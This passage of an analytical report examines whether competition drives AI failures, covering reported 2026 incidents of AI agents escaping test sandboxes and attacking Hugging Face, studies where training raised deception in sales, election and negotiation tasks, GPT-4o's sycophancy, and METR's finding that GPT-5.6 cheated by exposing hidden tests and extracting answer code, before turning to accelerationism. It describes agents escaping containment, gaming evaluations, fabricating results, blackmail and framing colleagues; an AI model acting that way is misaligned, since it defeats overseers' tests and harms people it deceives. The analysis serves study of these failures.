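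The easiest alternative explanation to assess is a contractor's mistake. This could account for Anthropic's three cases, because one badly connected test system can cause several incidents, but not for the attack on Hugging Face, which started from OpenAI's own systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI has said other incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from that attack. A monopolist could also hire a careless contractor, so competition would matter only if the developer had chosen Irregular for speed or had skipped checking its work to save time.

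Another explanation is that the models became capable faster than anyone learned to contain them. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents combined several unknown flaws. Woodward, an expert, told Scientific American that this ability to combine weaknesses and keep going stood out, although he also called it "probably slightly reckless in some ways" to let the agent get so far. A careful developer with the same models and no competitors could well have been surprised the first time.

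Surprise explains the escape in May better than the one in July. By July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet, cooperate without permission and take over an internal service. The company had the information it needed to expect another attempt, but the people who had that information were not the ones who decided to restart the tests.

This explanation also overlaps with competition, which may have led OpenAI to develop these models sooner and left it less time to learn how to contain them. Even if the models' capabilities grew faster than OpenAI's ability to contain them, that doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't wait until it could.

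The remaining explanation is ordinary error. Even in many large organisations that are not rushing to beat competitors, on-call staff misjudge alerts and warnings get lost between teams. Most of the failures OpenAI describes are of this kind. Its remedies fit this explanation, since they include clearer rules on when staff must report a problem and who can stop a test.

Even a strict promise to pause might not have prevented this accident. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), experts argue that the models may already have reached a level of danger at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. But companies rely on tests to find out whether a model is that dangerous, and this accident happened during a test, so it could also have happened to a developer that never released a dangerous product.

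A monopolist running these tests would therefore probably have had some kind of escape. It is less certain that a monopolist would have left the agents unmonitored, or restarted the tests so soon after one of its own systems had been taken over. Competition could have influenced those decisions, but the published evidence doesn't show that it did. After the incident became public, OpenAI paused some of its training and held back its largest planned run, at what it calls significant cost. OpenAI was evidently able to slow down, at least once the danger was undeniable, which makes it harder to argue that competition had left it no choice in June.

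### What would settle the question

The outside investigation wasn't designed to find out whether OpenAI had been hurrying. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The questions didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had handled its own investigation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and did remove some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

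METR had called for broader independent investigations before that report appeared. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

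Such an investigation could separate bad training from bad luck, but it would still need management records to identify competitive pressure. The most useful would be:

- **Schedules.** Did anyone need the ExploitGym results by a certain date, and did that date move when a competitor announced something?
- **The decision to restart.** Who approved it on 7 July, and had anyone asked for more time?
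- **Waived reviews.** Did OpenAI skip or shorten a security check that its own rules required?
- **Requests for monitoring.** Had staff asked to monitor these tests before July, and did managers refuse because they wanted the computing power for training?

A refused request for more time or more monitoring would be strong evidence that rivalry contributed if it mentioned Anthropic. If nobody had asked for either, and the tests had no deadline, ordinary error would be the better explanation.

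Incident counts are of little use for comparing companies unless we know how many agents each company runs. Suppose one developer runs ten million test agents and has four escapes, while another runs one million and has two. The second has fewer incidents but five times the rate. A fair comparison would also have to account for how hard each company looks for incidents. Anthropic found its three cases only when it searched for them, so a developer that never searches could appear to have the best record.

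The AI Security Institute could provide a useful comparison because it tests advanced models but has no products to sell. If agents escaped from its tests about as often as from companies' tests of the same models on similar tasks, commercial pressure on the testers would seem a less important cause. The comparison would not show whether commercial pressure affected training, though, because the institute tests models that competing companies have already built.

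## What does an AI system learn when it is trained to outdo rivals?

Competition can lead a company to skip tests or overlook warnings, but it can also change what the company trains its models to do. A company that needs to win customers may train a model to increase sales, clicks or user approval. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raises these measures, including behaviour that nobody wanted. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a training process that had rewarded similar break-ins. A company could cause harm this way even if it completed all its safety tests on schedule.

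This explanation combines three claims:

- Competition leads a company to choose a training target that it would otherwise have avoided or given less weight.
- Training exploits flaws in the target, so if misleading people or cheating raises the score, the model learns to do it.
- The learned behaviour spreads, so a model that cheats at one kind of task also misbehaves at others.

Any of these could be true without the others. Most experiments test whether training leads a system to exploit flaws or whether bad behaviour spreads, and very few test whether competition led developers to choose the target.

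### A sales assistant that learns to exaggerate

A score can favour dishonesty, as an invented example shows. An online shop trains an AI sales assistant that sometimes exaggerates when it describes products. Accurate replies lead 10 customers in 100 to buy, and exaggerated ones lead 12. At first, the assistant exaggerates in 5 percent of its replies. Each round of training favours the two styles in proportion to their sales rates, so the ratio of exaggerated to accurate replies grows by a fifth each time.

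A quarter of replies are exaggerated after 10 rounds, half after about 16 and 93 percent after 30. Nobody at the shop asked for exaggeration, and this can happen without the assistant intending to deceive.

The result depends on what the shop counts. Suppose 3 of the 12 customers who believed an exaggerated reply return the product, and nobody returns one after an accurate reply. If the shop subtracts returns from the score, exaggeration earns 9 and accuracy earns 10. After 30 rounds, the assistant exaggerates in only about 0.2 percent of its replies.

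Suppose exaggeration sells 20 percent more mainly because it takes customers from a rival shop, and would sell only 5 percent more without the rival. Exaggerated replies would then reach half of the total in 16 rounds with the rival and about 60 without it. Competition makes the problem arrive sooner in this example, but the score is flawed with or without a rival because it ignores returns. Competition could also help if disappointed customers moved to the rival and the shop scored its assistant on repeat purchases, because accurate replies would then score better.

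### Training models to win customers, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a similar experiment with two real models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are small and free to download. Each model had to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

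A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people. For each source, it read two messages, commented on them in character and picked one. El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model being trained learns to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that came before it. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what each member of the audience thought.

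Training made the models more persuasive. After text feedback, Llama beat its untrained version in 55.9 percent of sales contests, 54.9 percent of election contests and 52.4 percent of social media contests. Qwen's figures were 50.5, 53.0 and 57.5 percent. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for problems. These are the shares of messages with each problem before and after text feedback:

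| Task and problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: contains figures that aren't in the source | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: uses populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: contains figures that aren't in the source | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encourages unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

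Nine of the ten rates rose. In one pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. In one post, it wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, though the source reported at least 78 deaths. El and Zou call invented figures disinformation. They also count populist language, which they think oversimplifies issues and divides people, as a sign of misalignment. That choice is more debatable because some voters want populist candidates, so the rise in false claims is better evidence of harm.

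### How strong is the evidence from Moloch's Bargain?

The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than the detailed results do, because it sometimes pairs a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent, and the 14 percent rise comes from text feedback. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The social media figures, a 7.5 percent gain and 188.6 percent more disinformation, come from the same model and method.

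Some of the large percentages also describe small changes. The 188.6 percent rise means about 31 more posts with invented figures in every thousand, which is still a clear increase. Llama's 14 percent rise in misrepresentation means about 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024 instead of 23. GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times, and it rated 1.8 to 2.5 percent of the untrained Llama's pitches as misleading, compared with 2.5 to 2.7 percent of the trained model's. A difference this small could come mostly from inconsistency in the checking.

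The models also didn't always gain by being less honest. After training on text feedback, Qwen misrepresented products about 40 percent more often but its sales barely rose, so dishonesty seems to have been a side effect of the training rather than a way to win. On social media, Llama won more contests while inventing fewer figures.

The simulated audience is another weakness. Its members had to buy one of the two products, and they never found out whether a description was true. Their personalities came from a collection of character biographies that includes fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again learned to win. Misrepresentation rose 18 percent on average and populism 19 percent, but invented election figures didn't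 change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell 6 percent.

El and Zou also showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. This is very close to the result with simulated customers, so the models learned something that persuades humans. The result doesn't show that deception persuaded them. It is also less certain than the statistical test suggests, because the test treats the 925 answers as independent when they came from 38 people judging 49 products.

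The experiment's main limit as evidence about competition is that every version of it was a contest. During training, both messages came from the same model, and the audience picked the one it preferred. A monopolist could do the same by testing two drafts of an advertisement on its customers and training a model on the winner. El and Zou therefore show that training on an audience's choices can increase deception, but they don't show that having rivals does.

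### Bargaining for profit

Negotiation gives a model a more direct reason to mislead, since every cent one side gains comes from the other. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had AI buyers and sellers bargain over groceries. A seller might accept as little as $1 for a bag of rice, while the buyer would pay up to $2. In some versions, only one of them knew both limits. Another model scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful, even against one's own interest).

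The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for its share of the gap between the two limits. Training the buyer lowered the price by 45 percent of the gap, or 45 cents in the rice example. Training the seller raised the price by 35 or 47 percent of the gap, depending on the training method. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 for the buyer and by as much as 0.72 for the seller. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money by agreeing.

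When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, it reached fewer deals, and the two sides together lost up to 14 percent of the available gain. This resembles a race in which each competitor gets stronger but all end up worse off.

It is less clear whether dishonesty raised the trained model's earnings. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested five models without extra training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The side that knew both sides' limits usually misled the other but got a worse deal, because it gave way to its opponent's opening demands. The trained model's messages stayed bland while its offers became more aggressive. It may therefore have earned more by demanding more, while also becoming less honest.

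Other studies also find that lying helps only a little or only in moderation. *PieArena* (2026) analysed 3,270 negotiations between models and found that those that told one more lie per message than their opponent tended to get a share about 3 percentage points larger. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), strong models deceived more when their instructions allowed deception than when the instructions didn't mention it, but they won less often (66 percent of the time rather than 80 percent). Training a model to win therefore wouldn't necessarily make it as dishonest as possible.

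Training doesn't always change a model's honesty much. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that 50 steps of reinforcement learning raised a model's rate of deception by only 2 percentage points when the reward favoured business results, and lowered it by 2 points when the reward favoured honesty. Either change could have been due to chance. Fifty steps is a short run, so longer training might have had a larger effect. A different method in the study, training on examples chosen for honesty, did make the model lie less often.

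Each bargaining game was a single encounter, so a cheated buyer couldn't refuse to deal with the seller again or warn others, as buyers in real markets can. A model trained over many dealings with the same customers might learn that honesty is profitable.

### When users approve of the wrong thing

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

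OpenAI had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable reply to a better one. OpenAI thinks that the new reward and several other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. None of the changes had looked harmful when the company tested it separately.

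Like the training, OpenAI's checks before the launch failed to account for sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and its standard test results looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. It finished releasing the model on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

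In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces on OpenAI's user forum, the company said that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". The invented shop's score had the same flaw because it counted sales before any customer had time to return a product.

This episode is good evidence that models learn to exploit a flawed training target, because it happened in a real product and the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own mistake. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs-up reward mattered, since OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It also provides little evidence about competition, since OpenAI doesn't mention rivals in its account. A company that could lose users to a competitor has a strong reason to care about their approval, but so does a monopolist that wants people to use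 its product more.

OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and would block a release over a model's behaviour even if its metrics looked good. These remedies suggest that the company could have prevented the problem, but it doesn't say whether it rushed the April launch.

### Cheating that spoils the measurement

A model that games scores can also make safety tests harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

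METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. By cheating, it means exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model built its early submissions so that they would reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depends almost entirely on how one counts these attempts:

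| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the test to measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and excluding the attempts removes several of the long tasks that are most informative about its ability. METR still concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of others. It based this partly on other test results from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI progress, so the cheating made METR more dependent on the company whose model it was evaluating.

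OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

These results don't show how the model came to cheat. METR notes that the wording of its instructions can affect how often the model cheats, so some of the cheating may be specific to its test. But the cheating wasn't limited to METR's tasks. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its safety document for GPT-5.6.

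METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, and worries more about future models that might learn to hide it.

### From cheating to wider misalignment

So far, the harm has stayed close to the behaviour that training rewarded. It would be more serious if a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also became willing to harm people in other settings. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training produces broad misbehaviour.

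Anthropic reported such a case in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training process. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research, none of which was part of the coding tasks.

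The researchers had told the model how to cheat, so the study shows what may happen after a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training teaches cheating. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic keeps its models and training tasks private.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore tried to reproduce the result with models that anyone can download. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models of different sizes. They told the models about the possible cheats either in instructions that also asked them not to cheat or in about 70,000 invented articles and papers. All four models learned to cheat when given the instructions, but only the two Olmo models did when given the documents alone.

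Misalignment followed much less consistently. Golechha and colleagues averaged the rate of bad behaviour over six tests. The most misaligned models that had learned from instructions averaged 4 to 6 percent, and the cheating models that had read the documents averaged 6 to 13 percent. Much of this came from one test, in which an AI trading assistant can invent evidence of wrongdoing by a human colleague so that its firm will expand the AI's role. The worst model did so 65 percent of the time, but averaged only 2.4 percent over the other five tests.

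GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the four, cheated readily when it had the instructions but showed little increase in misalignment. Two of the models had also become more misaligned after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't explain the whole effect in those models. It therefore seems possible but not inevitable for cheating to lead to broader misalignment, and the outcome may depend on the model and how it learned to cheat.

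Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in another replication. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model than the one El and Zou used, on 103 programming problems with tests they had deliberately made wrong. An honest solution would fail, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. The experiment is therefore a reasonable imitation of a performance target that nobody can meet honestly, like the unsolved tasks that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

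Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on tests of blackmail, framing a colleague and other misconduct, while runs that never learned to cheat did not. This makes it more likely that cheating itself caused the change, although one base model isn't enough to tell how common the effect is.

### Changes in training that help

The most direct remedy is to remove the opportunity to cheat. When Jose and Stastny repaired the faults in their training tasks, the models didn't learn to cheat and were less misaligned. But a developer has to find the faults first, which OpenAI had trouble doing in its large training runs.

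A stranger remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats, but with permission it seems to learn only a trick for passing tests. A model that cheats against its developers' wishes may learn to disregard those wishes more generally. Anthropic found inoculation prompting the most reliable of the remedies it tried. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models given such a prompt still cheated but were about as well aligned as models that had never cheated. Golechha and colleagues, however, found no measurable benefit in their models.

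Jose and Stastny also tested whether a developer could apply this protection in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a helpful way to find faults in training tasks. The model then said it approved of cheating for this reason, and it kept to that view in debates. It still became misaligned when it learned to cheat, and more so than models that had not read the documents, with average misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Asking a model what it believes is therefore a poor way to predict how later training will change it.

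Developers can also make cheating less rewarding. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties for detected cheating with inoculation prompting, using a coding task and a medical conversation in which part of the reward encouraged sycophancy. The best methods performed about as well as training without the loophole. However, the experiments were small and used a known loophole, and developers can't penalize cheating they haven't detected.

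### Would a developer without rivals have the same problem?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as a natural result of reducing what people value to a single number or a pass mark. *Countdown-Code* (2026) concludes that an imperfect score and enough training can produce cheating in a model that otherwise behaves well. Neither explanation depends on competition, so a monopolist or a government laboratory should expect the same problem.

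Competition could make the problem worse, because a company that fears losing users has more reason to train on their approval and less time to wait for complaints that come later. The most direct evidence that competition has influenced training is the anonymous allegation about OpenAI's race with Anthropic. The evidence that models learn to exploit flawed training targets is much stronger than the evidence that competition led developers to choose those targets.

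Competition may also correct flaws that customers notice and dislike. Programmers, for example, can abandon a model that changes the tests instead of fixing the code. Flattery is harder to correct this way because users may enjoy it, at least for a while.

Developers can also refuse to train models for some of the goals customers want. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI accepted their sales and social media tasks but rejected their election task as unsafe. They could still train the downloadable models on that task.

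An experiment could test the effect of competition more directly by changing only whether a rival exists. Researchers could train copies of the same sales model on the same products. For some copies, customers would either buy or walk away, and for others they could also buy from a competitor. If the copies with a competitor became more deceptive, rivalry would be the likely cause. Customers should also learn whether the model's description of a product was true before they decide where to shop next. Otherwise, the experiment would leave out the main way competition might reward honesty.

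## Does the accelerationist idea of crisis fit a system that learns?

Training an AI system to win sales, votes or high test scores can teach it to mislead people or cheat. Someone who distrusts the AI industry might welcome this, on the theory that more competition will make the systems fail so badly that people demand something better. The theory resembles an old argument about capitalism often associated with accelerationism. But most well-known accelerationists don't make that argument, and it fits a system that stays the same under pressure better than one that learns.

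### Marx votes for free trade

In January 1848, Karl Marx told an audience in Brussels why he supported free trade. Britain had recently repealed the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, and its manufacturers were promising workers cheaper bread. Marx spent most of the speech, *On the Question of Free Trade* (1848), attacking these manufacturers. He argued that competition for jobs keeps wages close to what workers need to survive, so cheaper bread would lower their pay and raise profits. He noted that hand-loom weavers' wages had fallen from 28 shillings a week in 1815 to 5 in 1843, while the grain tax had cost a worker only about 3 pence a week.

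He voted for free trade anyway, because it "hastens the social revolution". He thought it would sharpen the conflict between workers and employers and make its cause easier to see. Workers could no longer blame tariffs for their poverty, so they would recognise capital itself as their "true enemy".

Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, explained the argument in an 1888 preface to the speech. Free trade lets industry grow as fast as it can, so factories produce more than people can buy, and crises keep returning. Society divides into a few rich owners and a mass of poor workers. Eventually society reaches a deadlock, and the only way out is to rebuild the whole economy.

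By then, Engels had forty years of evidence. Britain had boomed after it adopted free trade, recovered from a severe crisis in 1857, and seen its trade keep growing until another panic in 1866. Engels attributed part of the boom to new goldfields, railways and steamships. He still expected capitalism to collapse, but he now thought that the choice between free trade and tariffs would make "hardly any" difference to when it did. If so, Marx's reason for voting for free trade had largely disappeared.

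### What later accelerationists want

The slogan "accelerate the process" comes from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who took it from Nietzsche. They were asking whether poor countries should withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised, or go further into it. The process is deterritorialization, in which markets detach people, goods and customs from the places and traditions that once gave them meaning. Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism depends on this process but also has to restrain it, so pushing it further might lead beyond capitalism.

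Deleuze and Guattari think societies thrive on their own crises. "No one has ever died from contradictions," they write. When workers demand a share of the profits, for example, capitalism can make room for unions and carry on.

The British philosopher Nick Land kept the idea of acceleration without the hope that it would bring liberation. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he describes capitalism as a positive feedback loop in which commerce and industry stimulate each other's growth. A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct any departure from a set temperature, but Land's loop has no such target. "Its only purpose is itself," he writes, and he calls humanity its "temporary host".

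In a passage that Steven Shaviro quotes in *No Speed Limit* (2015), Land also describes the history of capitalism as an artificial intelligence assembling itself from human resources. He therefore treats capitalism and machine intelligence as a single process, and he doesn't promise that people will benefit from it.

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a socialist version of accelerationism in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013). They want to replace capitalism but keep its technology and use it to shorten working hours and plan the economy. As an example, Shaviro cites the critic Fredric Jameson, who suggested that a future communist society might want to use Walmart's distribution system. Srnicek and Williams accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration, since an economy can change very fast but only in ways that are profitable. They also insist that technology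 is never enough without political action.

Effective accelerationism is a more recent movement with support among technology executives. Its followers want companies to develop AI with little regulation, and they expect this to solve human problems and eventually spread consciousness through the universe. They hope for abundance and don't think a crisis is needed to reach it.

Some far-right extremists also call themselves accelerationists. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Benjamin Noys (2025) writes that they use violence to worsen social conflict. They do want a breakdown, but Noys compares their methods with those of Italian extremists in the 1970s, who hoped that disorder would lead to authoritarian rule.

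In a recent book reviewed in Newson's *Artificial reason* (2026), Peter Wolfendale, a philosopher on the left of the accelerationist movement, calls it a "persistent misunderstanding" that accelerationists want to deepen misery to bring on a revolution. He compares the end of capitalism with the end of feudalism, a long and complicated change that people could have helped along. In a post quoted in Neon Vagabond's *Deleuze and Guattari*, he says that none of the writers in the movement's main anthology wanted to rush capitalism to its doom, not even Land, because Land likes capitalism.

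Wolfendale tries to clear both Marx and the later writers of arguing that worse conditions bring a better order. He seems right about the later writers, but the argument does come mostly from Marx and Engels. Marx supported a policy that he thought would hurt workers, because he thought it would bring revolution closer, though he didn't want misery for its own sake. Engels wrote that socialists should want capitalism to grow as quickly as possible, so that it would reach its deadlock sooner.

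### Noys and other critics

Noys coined the word "accelerationism" in 2010 to criticise the idea. He agrees that accelerationists were right to question the left's fear of technology, but thinks most of them replaced it with equally uncritical enthusiasm. His main objection is that they treat technology as a mythical force rather than something that particular people own and direct. They then overlook who controls it and offer only the "pseudo-solution of merging with technology". Noys adds that effective accelerationism has ended up siding with the capitalist market, and that the right-wing versions of accelerationism have proved more durable than the left-wing ones.

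Gardiner's *Critique of Accelerationism* (2017) discusses a simpler objection from the Italian theorist Franco Berardi, who thinks acceleration only makes capital more powerful. Berardi instead recommends ironic detachment, art and a kind of therapy, which might help people live with capitalism but would hardly change how companies build AI.

Srnicek and Williams have a good reply to Noys, because they call for the control that he says accelerationists forget. They want collective planning and public takeover of the platforms on which the economy runs. *Peter Wolfendale's Brief 8-Point Response to Fred Turner's Critique of Accelerationism* makes a related point, calling it a "severe misreading" to equate faster technology with the spread of capitalism. Noys's complaint about myth therefore fits Land and effective accelerationism better than it fits the manifesto.

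The manifesto is still open to Berardi's objection. Its three medium-term goals are to build new intellectual institutions, reform the media and rebuild working-class power, which would all take many years. Until they are met, faster technology mainly helps the people who already own it.

Redirecting technology also requires a way to tell good uses from bad ones. Newson doubts that Wolfendale has one, because his basic principle is to increase freedom. She compares medical treatments that relieve distress with the use of Musk's AI system Grok to make pornographic images of real people. Both let people do something new, so explaining why only the treatments deserve support requires an idea of justice as well as freedom.

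### A bridge and a learner

The crisis argument in Marx and Engels has four steps:

1. Pressure exposes a system's contradictions, meaning conflicts built into the way it works. Engels's main example is that industry produces more than people can buy.
2. The contradictions cause a breakdown.
3. People see the breakdown and understand what caused it.
4. Something better replaces what broke.

None of these writers tests the steps on an AI system in training, so the comparisons with AI that follow are this report's extrapolations from their ideas.

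The argument works best for something like a bridge, which fails at a certain load and doesn't get stronger from being loaded. Engineers can load a copy until it collapses, and the result applies to every bridge of the same design.

A system that learns changes in response to stress. If a developer finds that its model cheats on a test and trains it not to, anyone who repeats the test is examining a different system from the one that failed. The new version will probably cheat less on that test, but it may have become more honest or it may have learned to cheat in a way that the test doesn't detect.

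AI systems resemble both in some ways. A released model usually stays the same until its developer retrains it, so in the short run it is more like a bridge. Agents can still change their approach during a task, as OpenAI's did when they met barriers. Over months, the company collects failures and trains new versions, so the model and the company together are the learner.

The same is true of capitalism if Deleuze and Guattari are right that it absorbs its crises by changing its rules. Srnicek and Williams also observe that any political tactic becomes less effective as opponents adapt to it. The bridge was therefore a doubtful comparison even before anyone applied the argument to AI.

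### What pressure exposes

The closest thing to a contradiction in an AI system is a gap between what the developer rewards and what the developer wants. To see how pressure can affect this gap, suppose an AI system answers customers' billing questions and gets 100 in every 10,000 wrong. Customers report 80 of these errors and miss the other 20. The company retrains the system every month, and each retraining halves the number of errors they report.

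| Wrong answers in every 10,000 | At the start | After five months, if retraining fixes the cause | After five months, if some errors only become harder to spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers report | 80 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Customers miss | 20 | 0.6 | 39 |

In the middle column, retraining has made the system more reliable by correcting whatever caused its mistakes, so the errors that customers used to miss have also halved every month.

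In the last column, the system has partly learned to satisfy the measure instead. It still makes a quarter of the errors that vanished from the complaints, but words them so plausibly that customers don't notice. The pressure has helped somewhat, since the system makes fewer than half as many errors as before. But customers miss more than nine in ten of the remaining errors, and the company's complaint figures are the same as if the system had fixed the cause.

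The system could also fail in a way that neither row of the table covers. For example, it might learn to calm angry customers by telling them what their neighbours pay. Its answers could all be correct, and nobody would be checking whether they breached anyone's privacy.

A system that never changed would keep producing 80 complaints for every 10,000 answers. As more people used it, complaints would pile up until the company had to replace it. The crisis argument predicts this outcome, but retraining prevents it in all three cases.

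### Whether the system breaks

Pressure can still break a system that learns if the pressure grows faster than the system adapts. Suppose a system carries half the load it can bear, and the load grows by 10 percent a month. If its capacity stays fixed, it fails in the eighth month. If its capacity grows by 5 percent a month, it fails in the fifteenth, and if its capacity grows by 10 percent a month, it never fails.

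If an accelerationist who wants a collapse responded to this by pushing harder, the extra speed would probably overwhelm the people who are supposed to correct the system before it overwhelmed the system itself. Whatever adapts most slowly under pressure tends to break first. Land thinks the time available for decisions is shrinking and that institutions can no longer keep up. Legislatures adapt more slowly than AI companies, and safety researchers may too.

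Even a real breakdown may be part of a system's recovery. Sharzer (2018), in *Accelerationism and the Limits of Technological Determinism*, explains that Marx saw capitalism as growing through crises. In Marx's theory, only labour creates new value, so the rate of profit tends to fall when companies replace workers with machines. A recession can restore profits by lowering wages and wiping out older equipment. Shaviro gives the example of the American banks that the government rescued in 2008, which went back to the practices that had caused the crash.

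### Why Land expects adaptation

Land takes this idea furthest. He sees no difference between destroying capitalism and intensifying it, because capitalism grows by destroying its own older forms. When a company fails, for example, its money and staff become available to other companies.

The same reasoning applies easily to AI. A developer learns from a failed model what to train against next. If the failure ruins the developer, rivals can hire its researchers and buy its chips. On this view, a crash is one way the industry improves, at least by its own standards, and more pressure would make it tougher. Land's argument therefore doesn't support the hope that pressure alone will discredit AI companies, even though he offers the most dramatic picture of AI out of control.

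There are also good reasons to doubt Land's prediction. It depends partly on his counting anything that keeps acceleration going as capital, so a rival system that accelerated too could not prove him wrong. Shaviro points out that Land ignores the half of Deleuze and Guattari's account in which capitalism holds back the changes it sets off.

An essay in the online journal e-flux argues that the engine of innovation Land admired has stopped, and that "capital alone will not deliver" a radically new society. Srnicek and Williams complained in 2013 that innovation had been reduced to slightly better consumer gadgets. Recent progress in AI makes both complaints about innovation look dated, but it doesn't show that capitalism alone will lead to a better society.

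Land's feedback loop is also an incomplete description of how companies build AI. The industry does have such a loop, since better models bring in money that pays for more computing power and still better models. But within each training run, the developer's score works more like a thermostat, pulling the model's behaviour towards a target that people choose. According to Newson, Wolfendale makes a similar distinction when he says that today's AI systems solve problems but their designers set the goals.

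Competition limits which training targets a company can realistically choose, but the company still has a choice. A rule that binds every company could change what all of them train for, a possibility Land's account leaves out.

### Whether anyone sees the cause

The crisis argument works only if people notice the failure and blame the right thing. Marx expected workers to do this because he thought free trade would remove the other explanations for their poverty and leave them with the true one.

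Removing limits on AI companies would not narrow down the explanations in the same way. If an accident happened after governments had repealed every safety rule, people could no longer blame the rules, but they could still blame a careless contractor, a misjudged alert or a surprisingly capable model, as they can for the incidents of 2026. The true cause would probably be harder to find, because companies in a greater hurry keep poorer records and have less time to investigate.

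If a company trains its AI system to avoid the failures that people complain about, the remaining failures are disproportionately ones that people don't see. Public anger could then fade while the danger grew. Shaviro describes something similar in the economy, where he thinks crisis has become permanent, never reaching a turning point. People can also get used to a steady series of AI incidents, especially if the company fixes each one quickly.

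### What comes next

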